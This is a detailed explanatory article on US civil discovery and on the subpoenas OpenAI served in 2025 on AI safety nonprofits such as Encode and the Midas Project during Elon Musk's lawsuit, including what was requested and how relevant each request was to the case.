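# Subpoenas and counter-litigation against AI safety advocacy organizations

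## How can a lawsuit between others reach an advocacy group?

In the United States, each side in a civil lawsuit can use the court's authority to obtain documents and testimony, even from people and organizations with no part in the dispute. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, used this power on groups that campaign on artificial intelligence in 2025. While defending itself against a suit by Elon Musk, one of its founders, it sent binding demands for documents to at least seven nonprofits that had criticized it. Companies can also sue their critics directly, and a group that sues an AI developer exposes its own files to requests from the developer's lawyers. Much of the argument over these practices concerns a few long-standing rules of civil procedure.

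### Who is in a lawsuit and who is not

The *parties* to a lawsuit are those who sue and those they sue. Musk is the plaintiff in his case, the party that brought it, and OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, are among the defendants. Everybody else is a *non-party*. Musk never sued Ilya Sutskever, who helped found OpenAI with him and Altman, so Sutskever is a non-party, but Musk's lawyers still questioned him under oath. A defendant can also sue back in the same case by filing a *counterclaim*, as OpenAI did in April 2025 when it accused Musk of harassing the company.

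*Discovery* is the stage of a lawsuit in which each side can compel others to hand over documents and testimony. Musk used it to get at OpenAI's internal plans for its restructuring. Parties to a lawsuit have to answer each other's requests, but to reach a non-party, a lawyer needs a *subpoena*, a legally binding demand for documents or testimony. *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025) describes two subpoenas that OpenAI served in early August 2025, one on Encode, an AI safety nonprofit, and one on Nathan Calvin, its general counsel.

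Outsiders sometimes choose to enter a case by filing an *amicus brief*, a written argument meant to inform the court's decision. Encode filed one in December 2024, supporting Musk's request that the judge halt OpenAI's restructuring.

A *SLAPP* (strategic lawsuit against public participation) is a suit that burdens someone for speaking or petitioning on a public matter. In a typical example, a property developer sues a resident for defamation after the resident opposes a project at a council meeting. The resident becomes a defendant and may owe damages, whereas a critic who is subpoenaed in a lawsuit between others remains a non-party and owes only documents or testimony, though producing them can be expensive.

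### Why American discovery reaches so far

The federal rules of civil procedure, which date from 1938, let a plaintiff start a case with a short statement of what happened and why it calls for a remedy, and provide evidence later. Much of that evidence is usually in the other side's files, so the rules give each side broad power to obtain it. The Supreme Court defended this approach in *Hickman v. Taylor* in 1947, reasoning that proper litigation requires both sides to know all the relevant facts.

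Under Rule 26, a lawyer may ask for any unprivileged material that is relevant to a claim or defense in the case, if the request is proportionate, meaning worth the burden of producing the material. The material need not be admissible at trial. For example, a lawyer can demand a relevant email that passes on a rumor, even though it would often be inadmissible as hearsay.

Other legal systems give judges more control over this power. In France and Germany, the court largely directs the gathering of evidence, and in England, a litigant who wants documents from someone outside the case must ask the court for an order. American judges mostly get involved when the lawyers disagree.

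Musk's case shows some of the range of discovery. Law360's *Musk v. Altman et al*, a running list of events in the litigation, includes a September 2025 ruling by a magistrate judge, a junior federal judge who often handles discovery disputes. The ruling required OpenAI to produce key planning documents about its restructuring, despite its objection that they could influence a future takeover bid by Musk. A month later the court let Musk send a subpoena by FedEx to a former interim chief executive of OpenAI, after process servers and investigators had tried 11 times to deliver it in person. Litigants in one case may also seek documents that surfaced in another. By February 2026, authors and newspapers suing OpenAI over copyright in New York wanted the personal journal of its president, Greg Brockman, after excerpts had come out in Musk's case. OpenAI asked the judge there to deny the request.

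Under Rule 45, any lawyer who may practice in a federal court can sign and issue a subpoena that carries the court's authority, without a judge's approval. The lawyer must notify the other parties before serving a demand for documents, and a court can penalize a lawyer who imposes an undue burden. But the judge normally hears of the demand only if somebody complains. A recipient can object in writing or file a motion to quash, which asks a judge to cancel or narrow the subpoena. The sender can file a motion to compel, which asks a judge to order the recipient to comply. A recipient who ignores the subpoena risks being held in contempt of court.

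The burden of objecting therefore falls on the recipient. This suits the courts, which could hardly review every request in every pending case. Banks and phone companies can manage it because they receive subpoenas constantly and employ people to deal with them. But a nonprofit with a handful of staff may have to find a lawyer before it can tell which demands are excessive.

Discovery can reach an advocacy group whether it has sued an AI company, filed an amicus brief in someone else's case, or only published, lobbied or petitioned.

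### Musk v. OpenAI

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit that aimed to develop artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that outperforms people) for the benefit of humanity. Musk gave it about $38 million. By 2017 the founders had concluded they needed a for-profit arm to raise enough money. Musk wanted control of it, the others refused, and he left the board in 2018. OpenAI created the for-profit arm in 2019 and later took $13 billion from Microsoft. Musk launched a competitor, xAI, in 2023.

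Musk first sued OpenAI in a California state court in February 2024, then dropped the case just before a hearing without giving a reason, according to ABC News' *Elon Musk drops lawsuit against ChatGPT-maker OpenAI without explanation*. He filed a new suit in federal court on August 5, 2024. He mainly argued that his donations had created a charitable trust, which is a legal duty to use the money for the purpose he gave it for, and that Altman and Brockman had breached that duty and enriched themselves.

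OpenAI was planning to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company that must weigh a stated mission alongside its shareholders' interests. Musk asked Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers to block the change while the case went on, but she refused in March 2025. Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* reported that she considered it "a toss-up" whether a charitable trust had ever existed. She also thought the public had enough at stake to justify an early trial.

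In February 2025 Musk and a group of investors offered $97.4 billion for the assets of the OpenAI nonprofit. OpenAI (2025) filed counterclaims against Musk and xAI on April 9, in which it called the offer a "sham bid" and presented it as the latest step in a campaign to damage the company. OpenAI alleged that the campaign also included press attacks, posts to Musk's more than 200 million followers, a pretextual demand for corporate records and harassing legal claims. It asked the court to order Musk to stop and to hold him responsible for the damage.

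Musk's complaint concerned promises that OpenAI's founders had made and what they did afterwards. OpenAI's counterclaims added Musk's recent conduct toward the company to the case. Discovery covers material relevant to the claims and defenses in a case, so OpenAI could now argue that documents with little connection to its founding were relevant.

Musk tried to have the counterclaims dismissed. According to Law360's *Some OpenAI Defenses Nixed In 'Over-Litigated' Musk Suit*, he argued that they targeted activity protected by the First Amendment, namely his warnings about the restructuring to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The argument also mattered to nonprofits, which were petitioning the same officials. On August 12, 2025, Gonzalez Rogers let the counterclaims proceed. Mealey's' *Musk Must Mount Fight Against UCL Counterclaims In OpenAI Suit, Judge Says* (2025) gives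 a narrow ground for her decision. She found that Musk's promotion of the bid in the media was too far removed from courtroom advocacy to be covered by the litigation privilege, a California rule that shields statements connected to court proceedings. She ruled only that OpenAI could try to prove its accusations under California's unfair competition law, not that they were true. The same order dismissed three of Musk's own claims, two of them for racketeering.

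The court let OpenAI pursue its counterclaim but limited discovery on it. On August 29 Law360 reported that a magistrate judge had blocked OpenAI, for the time being, from further discovery into the $97.4 billion offer, including any role Meta and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had played in it.

OpenAI completed its restructuring on October 28, 2025, while Musk's suit was still pending. The for-profit arm became OpenAI Group PBC. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, kept formal control and a stake of about 26 percent. The attorneys general of California and Delaware had negotiated conditions and did not oppose the restructuring. Musk's case thus became an attempt to undo it.

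### The verdict and what it left open

The trial opened in Oakland on April 27, 2026. Musk had brought dozens of claims, and the judge had picked three for early trial because of their public importance, according to Local News Matters' *The jury leaves us hanging*. The three were breach of charitable trust, unjust enrichment, and a claim that Microsoft had aided and abetted the breach. Musk had dropped his fraud claims just before the trial, Mekelburg and Burnson (2026) reported in *Musk drops fraud claims against OpenAI, Altman ahead of trial*. He wanted OpenAI and Microsoft to give up well over $100 billion, Altman and Brockman to lose their posts, and the court to dismantle the for-profit company.

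The counterclaims were not part of this trial, but evidence about the bid nearly came in by accident. On April 30, during Musk's cross-examination, his lawyers failed to object to a document. *OpenAI Judge Pauses Trial To Probe Musk Attys On $97B Bid* (Atkins, 2026) reports that this opened the door to wide-ranging and potentially damaging evidence about the bid, and that the judge paused the trial.

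On May 18, after less than two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued after the statute of limitations, the legal deadline for bringing a claim, had expired. According to The American Bazaar, the cutoff dates were August 5, 2021 for the first count, August 5, 2022 for the second and November 14, 2021 for the third. The first two dates are exactly three and two years before Musk's federal filing. The jury accepted that the harm he complained of happened before the cutoffs. The claim against Microsoft also failed because it depended on the charitable trust claim.

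The jury was only advisory, so the decision formally belonged to Gonzalez Rogers, who adopted the finding at once. Neither she nor the jurors decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its founding mission. The jurors also did not reach OpenAI's defense of "unclean hands", the argument that Musk's own misconduct should make him lose the case. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* describes that misconduct as his efforts to hire away OpenAI staff for a rival business.

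Parts of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI remained unresolved after the jury's verdict, though headlines such as Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) made the result sound final. Swift's *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about US antitrust claims* (2026) reported that both sides were already turning to a possible second trial on Musk's remaining antitrust claims. OpenAI's counterclaims also remained. On August 10, a year after the judge had let them proceed, MLex's *Musk replies to Altman's US counterclaims about OpenAI breakup, other disputes* (2026) reported that Musk had answered 127 of their allegations and raised an unclean-hands defense. At that point, OpenAI's claims about harassment and a "sham bid" were still undecided.

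Musk's lawyers announced an appeal on the day of the verdict. A party can normally appeal only once the whole case is over, so his lead lawyer, Steven Molo, said he would ask the court's permission to appeal before the remaining claims are resolved. Reports from that week describe an appeal in preparation and do not mention a filing. The appeal may be hard to win because appeal courts tend to defer to the trial court on questions of fact, such as when a claim expired. Gonzalez Rogers said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's finding (Fortune, 2026).

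Because the power to issue subpoenas comes from a live lawsuit, the parties can still subpoena outsiders while claims or counterclaims in the case are pending, within the timetable the judge sets.

### The bills in the background

During this case, some of the groups that OpenAI subpoenaed were working on legislation in California, where the company has its headquarters. Three bills come up repeatedly in the dispute.

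State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in 2024. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to adopt safety plans and keep the ability to shut a model down. It would also have let the state attorney general sue them over severe harms. OpenAI opposed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September.

SB 53, Wiener's narrower successor bill, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state, and it protects employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risks. Newsom signed it in September 2025, several weeks after Encode received its subpoena. Encode officially sponsored both bills.

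AB 501, a bill by Assemblymember Diane Papan, directly concerned the subject of Musk's lawsuit. Its early 2025 version would have restricted the conversion of a nonprofit AI developer such as OpenAI into a for-profit company. That April, Papan replaced the text with unrelated provisions about liens on aircraft.

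## What did OpenAI demand from nonprofits in 2025?

Lawyers do not normally file a non-party subpoena with the court when they send it, so the public usually learns of one only if the sender or the recipient discloses it. Details of OpenAI's subpoenas came out in stages. In September 2025 the San Francisco Standard, a local news outlet, reported that OpenAI had demanded that Encode produce documents about Musk and Meta. At least two other AI governance groups had received similar demands, according to a summary of that report in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gets Conspiracy-Brained, Subpoenas Nonprofits*.

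On October 10, Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, posted a fuller account on X. *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law* (Goldman, 2025) reports that Calvin had waited until Newsom signed SB 53 because he did not want the debate over the bill to become a story about Encode fighting OpenAI. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied the same day and published the list of documents the company had requested.

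OpenAI had subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits by October 15, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). OpenAI complained privately to NBC that a journalism fellowship had paid the story's author, but the company was frustrated with the funding and not with the reporting, according to Tani's *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (2025).

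### The seven known recipients

*These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025) names the seven groups, all of which had disclosed their subpoenas. Other groups may have received subpoenas without disclosing them. Michael Page, a former litigator who once worked at OpenAI, connected four of the seven to public campaigns against the company's restructuring. Page had worked with several of them on one of those campaigns, an open letter called Not For Private Gain, so he was not a neutral observer. *OpenAI #15*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces Page's posts along with statements by Calvin, Kwon and Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project.

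In the table, "by" means that the group's subpoena was public knowledge by that date.

| Group | What it does | Position on the restructuring | When OpenAI served it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encode | Campaigns for AI legislation, with three full-time staff | Filed an amicus brief against it and took part in two open letters | Early August 2025 |
| The Midas Project | Monitors the conduct of AI companies, with one employee | Published *The OpenAI Files*, a 50-page report on the company's history, and organized an open letter | August 19 |
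| Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity (CANI) | Campaigns on OpenAI's nonprofit obligations | Opposed the move toward a for-profit model | By September |
| Future of Life Institute | Works to reduce large-scale risks from AI | Critical of OpenAI, according to NBC News | October 2 |
| Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) | Does legal advocacy on the safety of new technology | Took part in the Not For Private Gain letter | By October 20 |
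| Ekō | Runs public campaigns about corporate conduct | Ran a petition to protect OpenAI's nonprofit mission | By October 20 |
| San Francisco Foundation | Makes charitable grants in the Bay Area | Asked the attorney general to protect the nonprofit's assets | By October 20 |

Judith Bell, chief impact officer of the San Francisco Foundation, told NBC News that OpenAI was in effect one of the largest nonprofits in history and had built up its assets for a charitable purpose. The foundation wanted independent governance for those assets and questioned how much of the new company the nonprofit would own. Other philanthropies made similar arguments, and in September several leading ones urged the attorneys general of California and Delaware to reject OpenAI's plan, according to the San Francisco Examiner's *Why advocates say OpenAI’s $100B nonprofit plan is a bad deal* (2025).

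The groups also had different ties to Musk and his lawsuit. Encode had filed a brief supporting him on one question. According to Page, the Midas Project, LASST and Ekō had filed nothing in the case, and all three, like Encode, had publicly criticized Musk. Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million for research grants in 2015.

The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions* reports that OpenAI suspected CANI of having a link to Musk because its chair lived in a house owned by Tesla Place, LLC. The homeowners, an elderly couple, told the Standard that their street had once been called Tesla Street. Gizmodo identifies the chair as Jeffrey Gardner, who prepares students for the law school admission test, and reports that OpenAI called him a "prop" for hiding an opponent's true identity.

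OpenAI apparently did not subpoena everyone who had campaigned against the restructuring. The Tech Oversight Project had released *The OpenAI Files* with the Midas Project, but it had not reported a subpoena when Field wrote about the others. Neither had Page, who joked that living in London helped. An American litigant generally has to go through a treaty procedure to get documents from someone in Britain.

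### How the subpoenas arrived

OpenAI sent separate, personal subpoenas to Calvin, Johnston and Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute. A subpoena to an organization covers the documents the organization controls. If its lawyer or founder receives one too, the demand can extend to that person's own phone and private email.

OpenAI may have made more of these personal demands. Gizmodo reports requests to Gardner and a subpoena to Encode's founder, Sneha Revanur. Gizmodo may be mistaken about Revanur, because Calvin and Krietzberg both describe only two subpoenas in Encode's case, one to the organization and one to Calvin.

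Johnston learned of his subpoena on the evening of August 19, when his roommate texted that a man was at the door with legal papers. OpenAI had hired an Oklahoma firm called Smoking Gun Investigations to deliver them. Johnston was traveling in California at the time, though he later wrote that he "got a knock at my door in Oklahoma". Field reports that two subpoenas, one for him and one for the Midas Project, eventually reached him by email. Each was 15 pages long.

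Tegmark received his in August, well before OpenAI served the institute itself on October 2.

Calvin's subpoena caused the most argument. By his account, a sheriff's deputy knocked on a Tuesday night as he and his wife sat down to dinner. He told Field he was so surprised that he fist-bumped the deputy and wished him a good night. Kwon said it should not have been a surprise. He said OpenAI's outside law firm had used its standard vendor, that deputies often work part-time as process servers, and that the vendor had called Calvin beforehand to arrange a time.

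Kwon was passing on what others had told the company. But the September article in the Standard, published before he and Calvin argued in public, gives his version some support. According to Al-Sibai's retelling in *A Strange Conspiracy Theory Is Reportedly Spreading Inside OpenAI*, Calvin took strange calls for several days before a deputy served him in Washington, DC, so somebody probably did call. Calvin could still have been surprised by the deputy if the callers never explained what they wanted.

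Delivering a subpoena by hand is ordinary in itself. Rule 45 requires the sender to deliver a copy to the person named, and many courts take this to mean delivery in person.

### The nine requests to Calvin

Kwon published the requests so that people could judge for themselves what OpenAI had sought. Their wording ("You or ENCODE") suggests that they come from the subpoena addressed to Calvin personally. Calvin said that in the subpoena sent to Encode's corporate address, OpenAI asked about the group's funders and any communications with Musk.

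In the paraphrase below, "Musk" includes his companies and anyone acting for him. OpenAI named two such people, Jared Birchall, who manages Musk's money, and Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI board member who works at Musk's company Neuralink. OpenAI asked for:

1. All documents about any part Musk played in founding Encode, including correspondence with him about it.
2. All documents about any involvement by Musk, Meta, Zuckerberg or the Future of Life Institute in Calvin's or Encode's advocacy, lobbying, public statements or policy positions on OpenAI or the lawsuit.
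3. All messages exchanged with Musk, Meta, Zuckerberg or the institute about OpenAI or the lawsuit, and all documents that refer to those messages.
4. All documents about any gift, grant, loan or investment that Musk made, or might have made, to Calvin or Encode, directly or indirectly.
5. Documents sufficient to show all of Encode's funding sources, with the identity of each contributor and the amount and date of each contribution.
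6. All documents about OpenAI's governance or organizational structure, and about any actual or possible change to it.
7. All documents about SB 53 or its potential impact on OpenAI, including any about Musk's involvement in Encode's work on the bill.
8. All documents about Musk's involvement in "An Open Letter to OpenAI", the letter that the Midas Project had organized.
9. All documents about the February 2025 bid by Musk's group, or about any other actual or possible bid for OpenAI or its assets.

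The requests about Encode's founding (No. 1), Musk's money (No. 4) and the open letter (No. 8) concern only Musk. If Musk had nothing to do with Encode, as Calvin says, Encode had nothing to hand over in response to them. Even thezvi, who is scathing about the subpoena as a whole, did not fault OpenAI for asking about Musk's donations.

The requests about outside involvement (No. 2) and messages (No. 3) look similar, but they also cover the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that works on many of the same issues as Encode. If the two groups had exchanged emails about OpenAI's restructuring, Calvin would have had to produce them even if they had no connection to Musk.

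Request No. 9 covers Musk's offer and any other bid by anyone. Encode probably had little to produce in response, since a three-person policy group is unlikely to have files on corporate takeovers.

The other three requests are not limited to Musk or Meta. In No. 5, OpenAI asked for "documents sufficient to show" Encode's funders. Encode could satisfy this with a single complete list, so it was a lighter demand than "all documents", which would cover every receipt and thank-you letter. But the list would still have given OpenAI the name of every donor. Ann O'Leary, one of OpenAI's lawyers, told the Standard that the company wanted to find funders with stakes in its competitors, which would include people other than Musk.

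Request No. 6 concerned OpenAI's structure, a subject on which Encode had been campaigning for months. OpenAI already had its own corporate records, as thezvi points out, but it lacked Encode's side of the debate, including drafts, strategy and conversations with allies.

The request about SB 53 (No. 7) drew the most criticism. It lists Musk's involvement only as an example, after the word "including", so it is not limited to material about him. Calvin took it to cover his private texts and emails with California legislators, college students and former OpenAI employees. The legislature was still debating the bill when the deputy came to his door.

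OpenAI also had an interest in SB 53. Goldman reports that in a letter to Newsom's office, the company had urged California to treat a developer as compliant if it had already signed a safety agreement with a federal agency or joined a framework such as the European Union's AI code of practice. Calvin argued that this could have exempted OpenAI and other large developers from key requirements. Kwon said OpenAI had not opposed the bill and had only commented on how to harmonize it with other standards.

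Kwon also defended the wording of the request. He said that asking for "all" documents was standard, that lawyers on each side then negotiate what the recipient will produce, and that critics were fixating on one word while ignoring hundreds of others that showed the real concern was Musk. He is right that opening demands are often broader than what the sender expects to get. Eight of the nine requests are for "all" documents or messages on their subject. But deleting the word from the SB 53 request would have made little difference, because the request would still have been for documents about a state bill. OpenAI's lawyers could have limited it to Musk by using the wording of their request about the open letter, which covers only his involvement.

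### What OpenAI asked the other groups for

Kwon also published the subpoena to Johnston and pointed out that it did not mention SB 53. Johnston said the Midas Project had received an identical one. OpenAI asked some narrower questions about Musk and Meta, but it also demanded all of the group's funding sources and all documents about OpenAI's governance, structure and possible changes to either. It also asked about any potential investment in OpenAI by a for-profit company.

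The demand could have covered a large part of the Midas Project's files, since the group had spent much of its time investigating OpenAI's governance. Johnston said that OpenAI was in practice asking the group to name everyone it had talked to about the restructuring, including reporters, congressional staff, allied groups, former OpenAI employees and ordinary citizens. According to Field, the material behind *The OpenAI Files* included confidential conversations with former OpenAI employees, and the group also held private information about people who had signed its open letter, which had more than 10,000 signatories.

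Johnston said he would happily have answered a question about whether Musk funded the Midas Project. He also noted that the group's tax filing showed income of less than $75,000 for the previous year, so any funding from Musk would have had to be small.

OpenAI asked LASST for all its documents about two California bills, AB 501 and SB 1047, according to Field and Page. AB 501 in its original form concerned the same subject as Musk's lawsuit. SB 1047 had nothing to do with the corporate form of AI developers, and Newsom had vetoed it about five months before Musk's bid for OpenAI. Including the subpoena to Encode, OpenAI sought advocates' files on three bills.

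OpenAI asked the San Francisco Foundation a few specific questions about its relationship with Musk, Zuckerberg and Meta. Bell told Field that OpenAI also asked for everything connected to OpenAI's own structure and governance, which she saw as an attempt to find out the foundation's strategy on the restructuring. She said that at a meeting months earlier, foundation staff had told OpenAI that the foundation had no relationship with Musk, financial or otherwise, and had asked about the restructuring but got no answers. OpenAI may have wanted documents to check that assurance, but this would not explain why it asked for everything on its governance.

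OpenAI made at least one other informal approach. Gizmodo reports that on a call with nonprofits that opposed the restructuring, an OpenAI representative suggested that competitors were funding them and asked them to "reveal themselves."

Less is public about the remaining subpoenas. Page posted an excerpt from Ekō's subpoena in which OpenAI requested all documents on its governance, and said that OpenAI had made the same request of Encode, LASST and the Midas Project. Page also said that all four groups had to identify all their funders. Anthony Aguirre, the executive director of the Future of Life Institute, said the subpoenas it had received were "quite broad", like those to Encode and others, but did not list the requests. As The Decoder summarizes it, the Standard's reporting on CANI describes OpenAI's suspicions and mentions a subpoena but does not give its wording.

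### How the groups answered

Encode handed over nothing. Calvin told Goldman that Encode had found a lawyer willing to work for free and had formally told OpenAI it would not produce documents because Musk did not fund it. On X, he described an objection explaining why he and Encode would not provide their private communications. Calvin had no documents about Musk and would not give OpenAI those about SB 53, so both accounts fit Kwon's statement that Calvin's lawyer had denied having some of the material and refused to provide the rest.

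Under Rule 45, a recipient who objects in writing on time does not have to produce the disputed documents unless a judge orders it. The objection is usually due within 14 days of service, or by the subpoena's compliance date if that comes first. After an objection, the sender can negotiate, go to court or give up.

Calvin wrote that OpenAI "never replied" to the objection, while Kwon wrote that OpenAI's lawyers had interacted with Calvin's and that both sides were civil and professional. Both accounts could be true if the lawyers talked before Encode sent its objection and OpenAI then let the matter drop. Kwon did not say that OpenAI had answered the objection, and he complained that most of the company's questions were still unanswered. The lawyers' letters would show whether OpenAI replied. Both men agree that OpenAI asked for Encode's documents and did not get them.

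Johnston also found a lawyer and talked with other groups that had received subpoenas. He learned that lawyers considered the requests unreasonable and that he did not have to produce everything. As of October 20, Field wrote, Johnston had "for now" avoided providing everything OpenAI wanted. That wording does not make clear whether he provided some of it.

The other five groups said less about their responses. Bell publicly criticized the San Francisco Foundation's subpoena, and Aguirre said the Future of Life Institute remained focused on its mission, but neither told Field what their organization had produced or refused. Field gives no outcome for LASST, Ekō or CANI either. According to The Decoder, the groups OpenAI targeted denied any ties to Musk or Meta.

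OpenAI could have filed a motion to compel against any group that refused. Goldman, Field and thezvi mention no such motion, and Calvin said he had heard nothing since his objection, which suggests that OpenAI had not filed one against Encode by October 10. The lack of press coverage does not rule out motions against the other groups. A motion might not appear on the docket of Musk's case in Oakland, because under Rule 45 these disputes go first to the federal court in the district where the recipient has to comply. For Johnston, that would probably have been in Oklahoma.

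OpenAI did go to court over its subpoena to Meta, a much larger recipient. Meta objected in July 2025, and by late August OpenAI was asking the court to order Meta to produce documents, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI lawyers question Meta’s role in Elon Musk’s $97B takeover bid*. OpenAI wanted Meta's communications about Musk's bid and its documents on any restructuring of OpenAI, which it had also asked the nonprofits about. TRT World's *Musk seeks to block OpenAI from accessing Meta docs in legal fight* (2025) reported that Musk and Meta both opposed the request, and that Meta argued OpenAI should get the documents from Musk.

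Meta was a more promising source on Musk's bid than a small nonprofit. OpenAI had already learned that Musk had talked to Zuckerberg about the bid, while Calvin said nobody at Encode had ever spoken to Musk. But the magistrate judge's late-August ruling also left OpenAI without an order against Meta, as Koenig reported in *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role* (2025). OpenAI had subpoenaed Encode and the Midas Project before the ruling, and it subpoenaed the Future of Life Institute about five weeks after.

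On October 10, eight days after the institute received its subpoena, Kwon wrote that discovery was closed. But the magistrate judge had told OpenAI only that discovery into Musk's bid had to wait. The company's counterclaims about the bid were still undecided in August 2026, and if the court reopens discovery for them, OpenAI could again ask outsiders for documents about it.

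## Was OpenAI entitled to ask?

No court appears to have ruled on whether OpenAI was entitled to the documents it demanded from the nonprofits. Under ordinary relevance rules, it had a reasonable basis for asking them about Musk. It had a much weaker basis for demanding their full donor lists and their files on OpenAI's restructuring, and almost none for demanding their files on AI safety bills.

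### OpenAI's case for the subpoenas

OpenAI's reasoning starts from its counterclaims, in which it alleged that Musk had designed a "campaign of harassment, interference, and misinformation" to clear the field for xAI, and that he often worked behind the scenes. By its account, Musk incorporated xAI in March 2023 without announcing it, and a few weeks later his lawyer demanded OpenAI's confidential documents, presenting Musk as a concerned former donor. OpenAI also alleged that in January 2025 he privately urged investors to stay out of Stargate, OpenAI's data center venture with Oracle and SoftBank. Musk also made his $97.4 billion offer partly on behalf of investors whom the offer letter did not name.

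A company that believed all this might well wonder whether Musk was also paying for petitions and open letters against it. Evidence of such payments could have helped OpenAI in court. OpenAI had to show that the bid was not genuine, and the payments would have suggested that it was part of a plan to damage the company. OpenAI also wanted an injunction, so it had to show that Musk was likely to do something similar again, and its counterclaims cite the wider campaign as evidence of that.

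Jason Kwon defended the subpoenas in two posts, which thezvi reproduces. In the first, he wrote that Encode was a surprising ally for Musk, had quickly filed in support of him, and had not fully disclosed its funding. He said OpenAI wanted to know whether Encode was working with anyone who had "a commercial competitive interest adverse to OpenAI". He also wrote that outsiders who insert themselves into a lawsuit are "subject to standard legal processes", and that a group with no relevant documents can simply say so.

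In his second post, about the other groups, Kwon wrote that after Musk sued, several organizations, "some of them suddenly newly formed like the Midas Project", had run campaigns backing Musk's opposition to the restructuring. He said this raised questions about their funding and possible coordination. Ann O'Leary had been blunter in September, when, according to The Decoder, she said the critics continued to "duck, dodge, bob, and weave on who is really funding them".

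Some of the case for asking is sound. Discovery exists to find evidence, so litigants do not need proof of a connection before they ask about one, and they do not have to accept a denial without checking it. A lawyer who asks too narrowly may not get another chance before the judge's deadline.

### What the documents could have proved

Until 2000, federal discovery covered anything relevant to a lawsuit's general subject matter, which might have included the whole controversy over OpenAI's restructuring. The judiciary has since narrowed the rule, so a request must now relate to something a party is trying to prove or disprove.

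OpenAI brought two counterclaims, one for unfair competition and one for interference with its business relationships. Both rest on the takeover bid, and the rest of the alleged campaign is mostly background. In the counterclaims, OpenAI did not name any of the seven nonprofits or accuse Musk of funding advocacy groups. It described his tactics as including certain acts "among other things", so it could have added others if it had found them. But to use a nonprofit's files, OpenAI would have had to show that Musk was involved with the group and that his involvement revealed something about the bid.

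The requests about Musk's money and contacts barely meet the relevance standard. Even evidence that he had funded or contacted the nonprofits might not have helped OpenAI much. The *Noerr-Pennington* doctrine generally protects people from liability for petitioning the government, even when they do it to hurt a competitor, unless the petitioning is a sham. If Musk had paid a nonprofit to lobby for a bill or to write to an attorney general, he would probably have had a good defense.

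Asking for every donor is harder to justify. O'Leary wanted to know whether the groups' backers held stakes in OpenAI's competitors, but the counterclaims were only against Musk and xAI. Evidence that a donor owned shares in Google would not have helped prove them. The best argument for a complete list is that Musk could have given money through an intermediary without the recipient knowing where it came from, and OpenAI could have checked the names against Musk's own records. But a company in a lawsuit with somebody rich could use the same argument to demand the donors of almost any critic.

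OpenAI's request for everything about its governance had some connection to Musk's claims, which also concerned the company's structure. But those claims depended on what the founders had promised and what they later did, and an advocate's opinion of the restructuring in 2025 could not prove either. OpenAI had a better argument for requesting the Midas Project's files, because the group had spoken to former OpenAI employees who might have seen relevant events. However, OpenAI knew who its former employees were and could have questioned them itself.

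The bills had the least to do with the lawsuit. Kwon's explanation was that Encode had publicly linked itself to both the suit and SB 53, which shows only that Encode worked on both. Musk endorsed SB 1047 in August 2024, but he did so on X, where OpenAI could read it. AB 501, the bill about conversions like OpenAI's, was closer to the case, since OpenAI was accusing Musk of urging state officials to act against the company. It would have been reasonable to ask whether Musk had any role in that bill, but OpenAI asked LASST for all its documents on the subject.

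### Was Musk a better source?

Rule 26 requires judges to limit discovery when a party can get the same information from a source that is more convenient, less burdensome or less expensive. Musk was already a party to the case and had to answer OpenAI's requests. If he had given money to any of the seven groups, he, his foundation or his money manager, Jared Birchall, would probably have had a record of it. One request to Musk could have covered all seven groups and any others OpenAI had not thought of.

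Meta had made a similar argument about its own documents. It also said that it had never joined Musk's bid (Fortune, 2025). Musk's lawyers said that he and xAI had already handed over documents about the bid (Free Malaysia Today, *Musk's lawyers try to stop OpenAI from obtaining bid documents from Meta*, 2025). OpenAI replied that its requests were targeted, and that it needed the documents partly because many conversations about the bid had allegedly been oral (Storyboard18, *Elon Musk's lawyers try to block OpenAI's bid to obtain Meta documents*, 2025).

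That was a decent reason to press Meta, since OpenAI already knew that Musk and Zuckerberg had talked about financing. It applies less well to the nonprofits, because a grant usually leaves bank and accounting records, while a conversation may leave none. If Musk had given incomplete answers about his donations, OpenAI would have had good grounds to ask the groups as well. Kwon did not mention in his posts whether OpenAI had asked Musk first.

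Joshua Achiam, who led OpenAI's mission alignment team, publicly questioned the need for the subpoenas, at what he called "possibly a risk to my whole career". He agreed that Musk was out to get the company but added that "there is so much that is public that we can fight him on".

### The groups that had filed nothing

Kwon's argument about outsiders who enter a lawsuit could apply to Encode, but not to the Midas Project, LASST or Ekō, which had filed nothing.

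The argument has limits even for Encode. Michael Page, the former litigator, pointed out that filing an amicus brief does not make a group a party to the case. He wrote that nonprofits file such briefs all the time on matters of public policy, and that it is "HIGHLY unusual" to subpoena them for it. Page also said Encode's brief included information about its funding. He sarcastically predicted that OpenAI would subpoena Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, who had also filed an amicus brief.

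The timing is also awkward for OpenAI. Encode's brief addressed whether halting the restructuring would serve the public interest. Judge Gonzalez Rogers refused to halt it in March 2025, and OpenAI served Encode with a subpoena about five months later. By then, information about Encode's funders could no longer help OpenAI answer the brief, though it might have been useful if Encode had filed another one.

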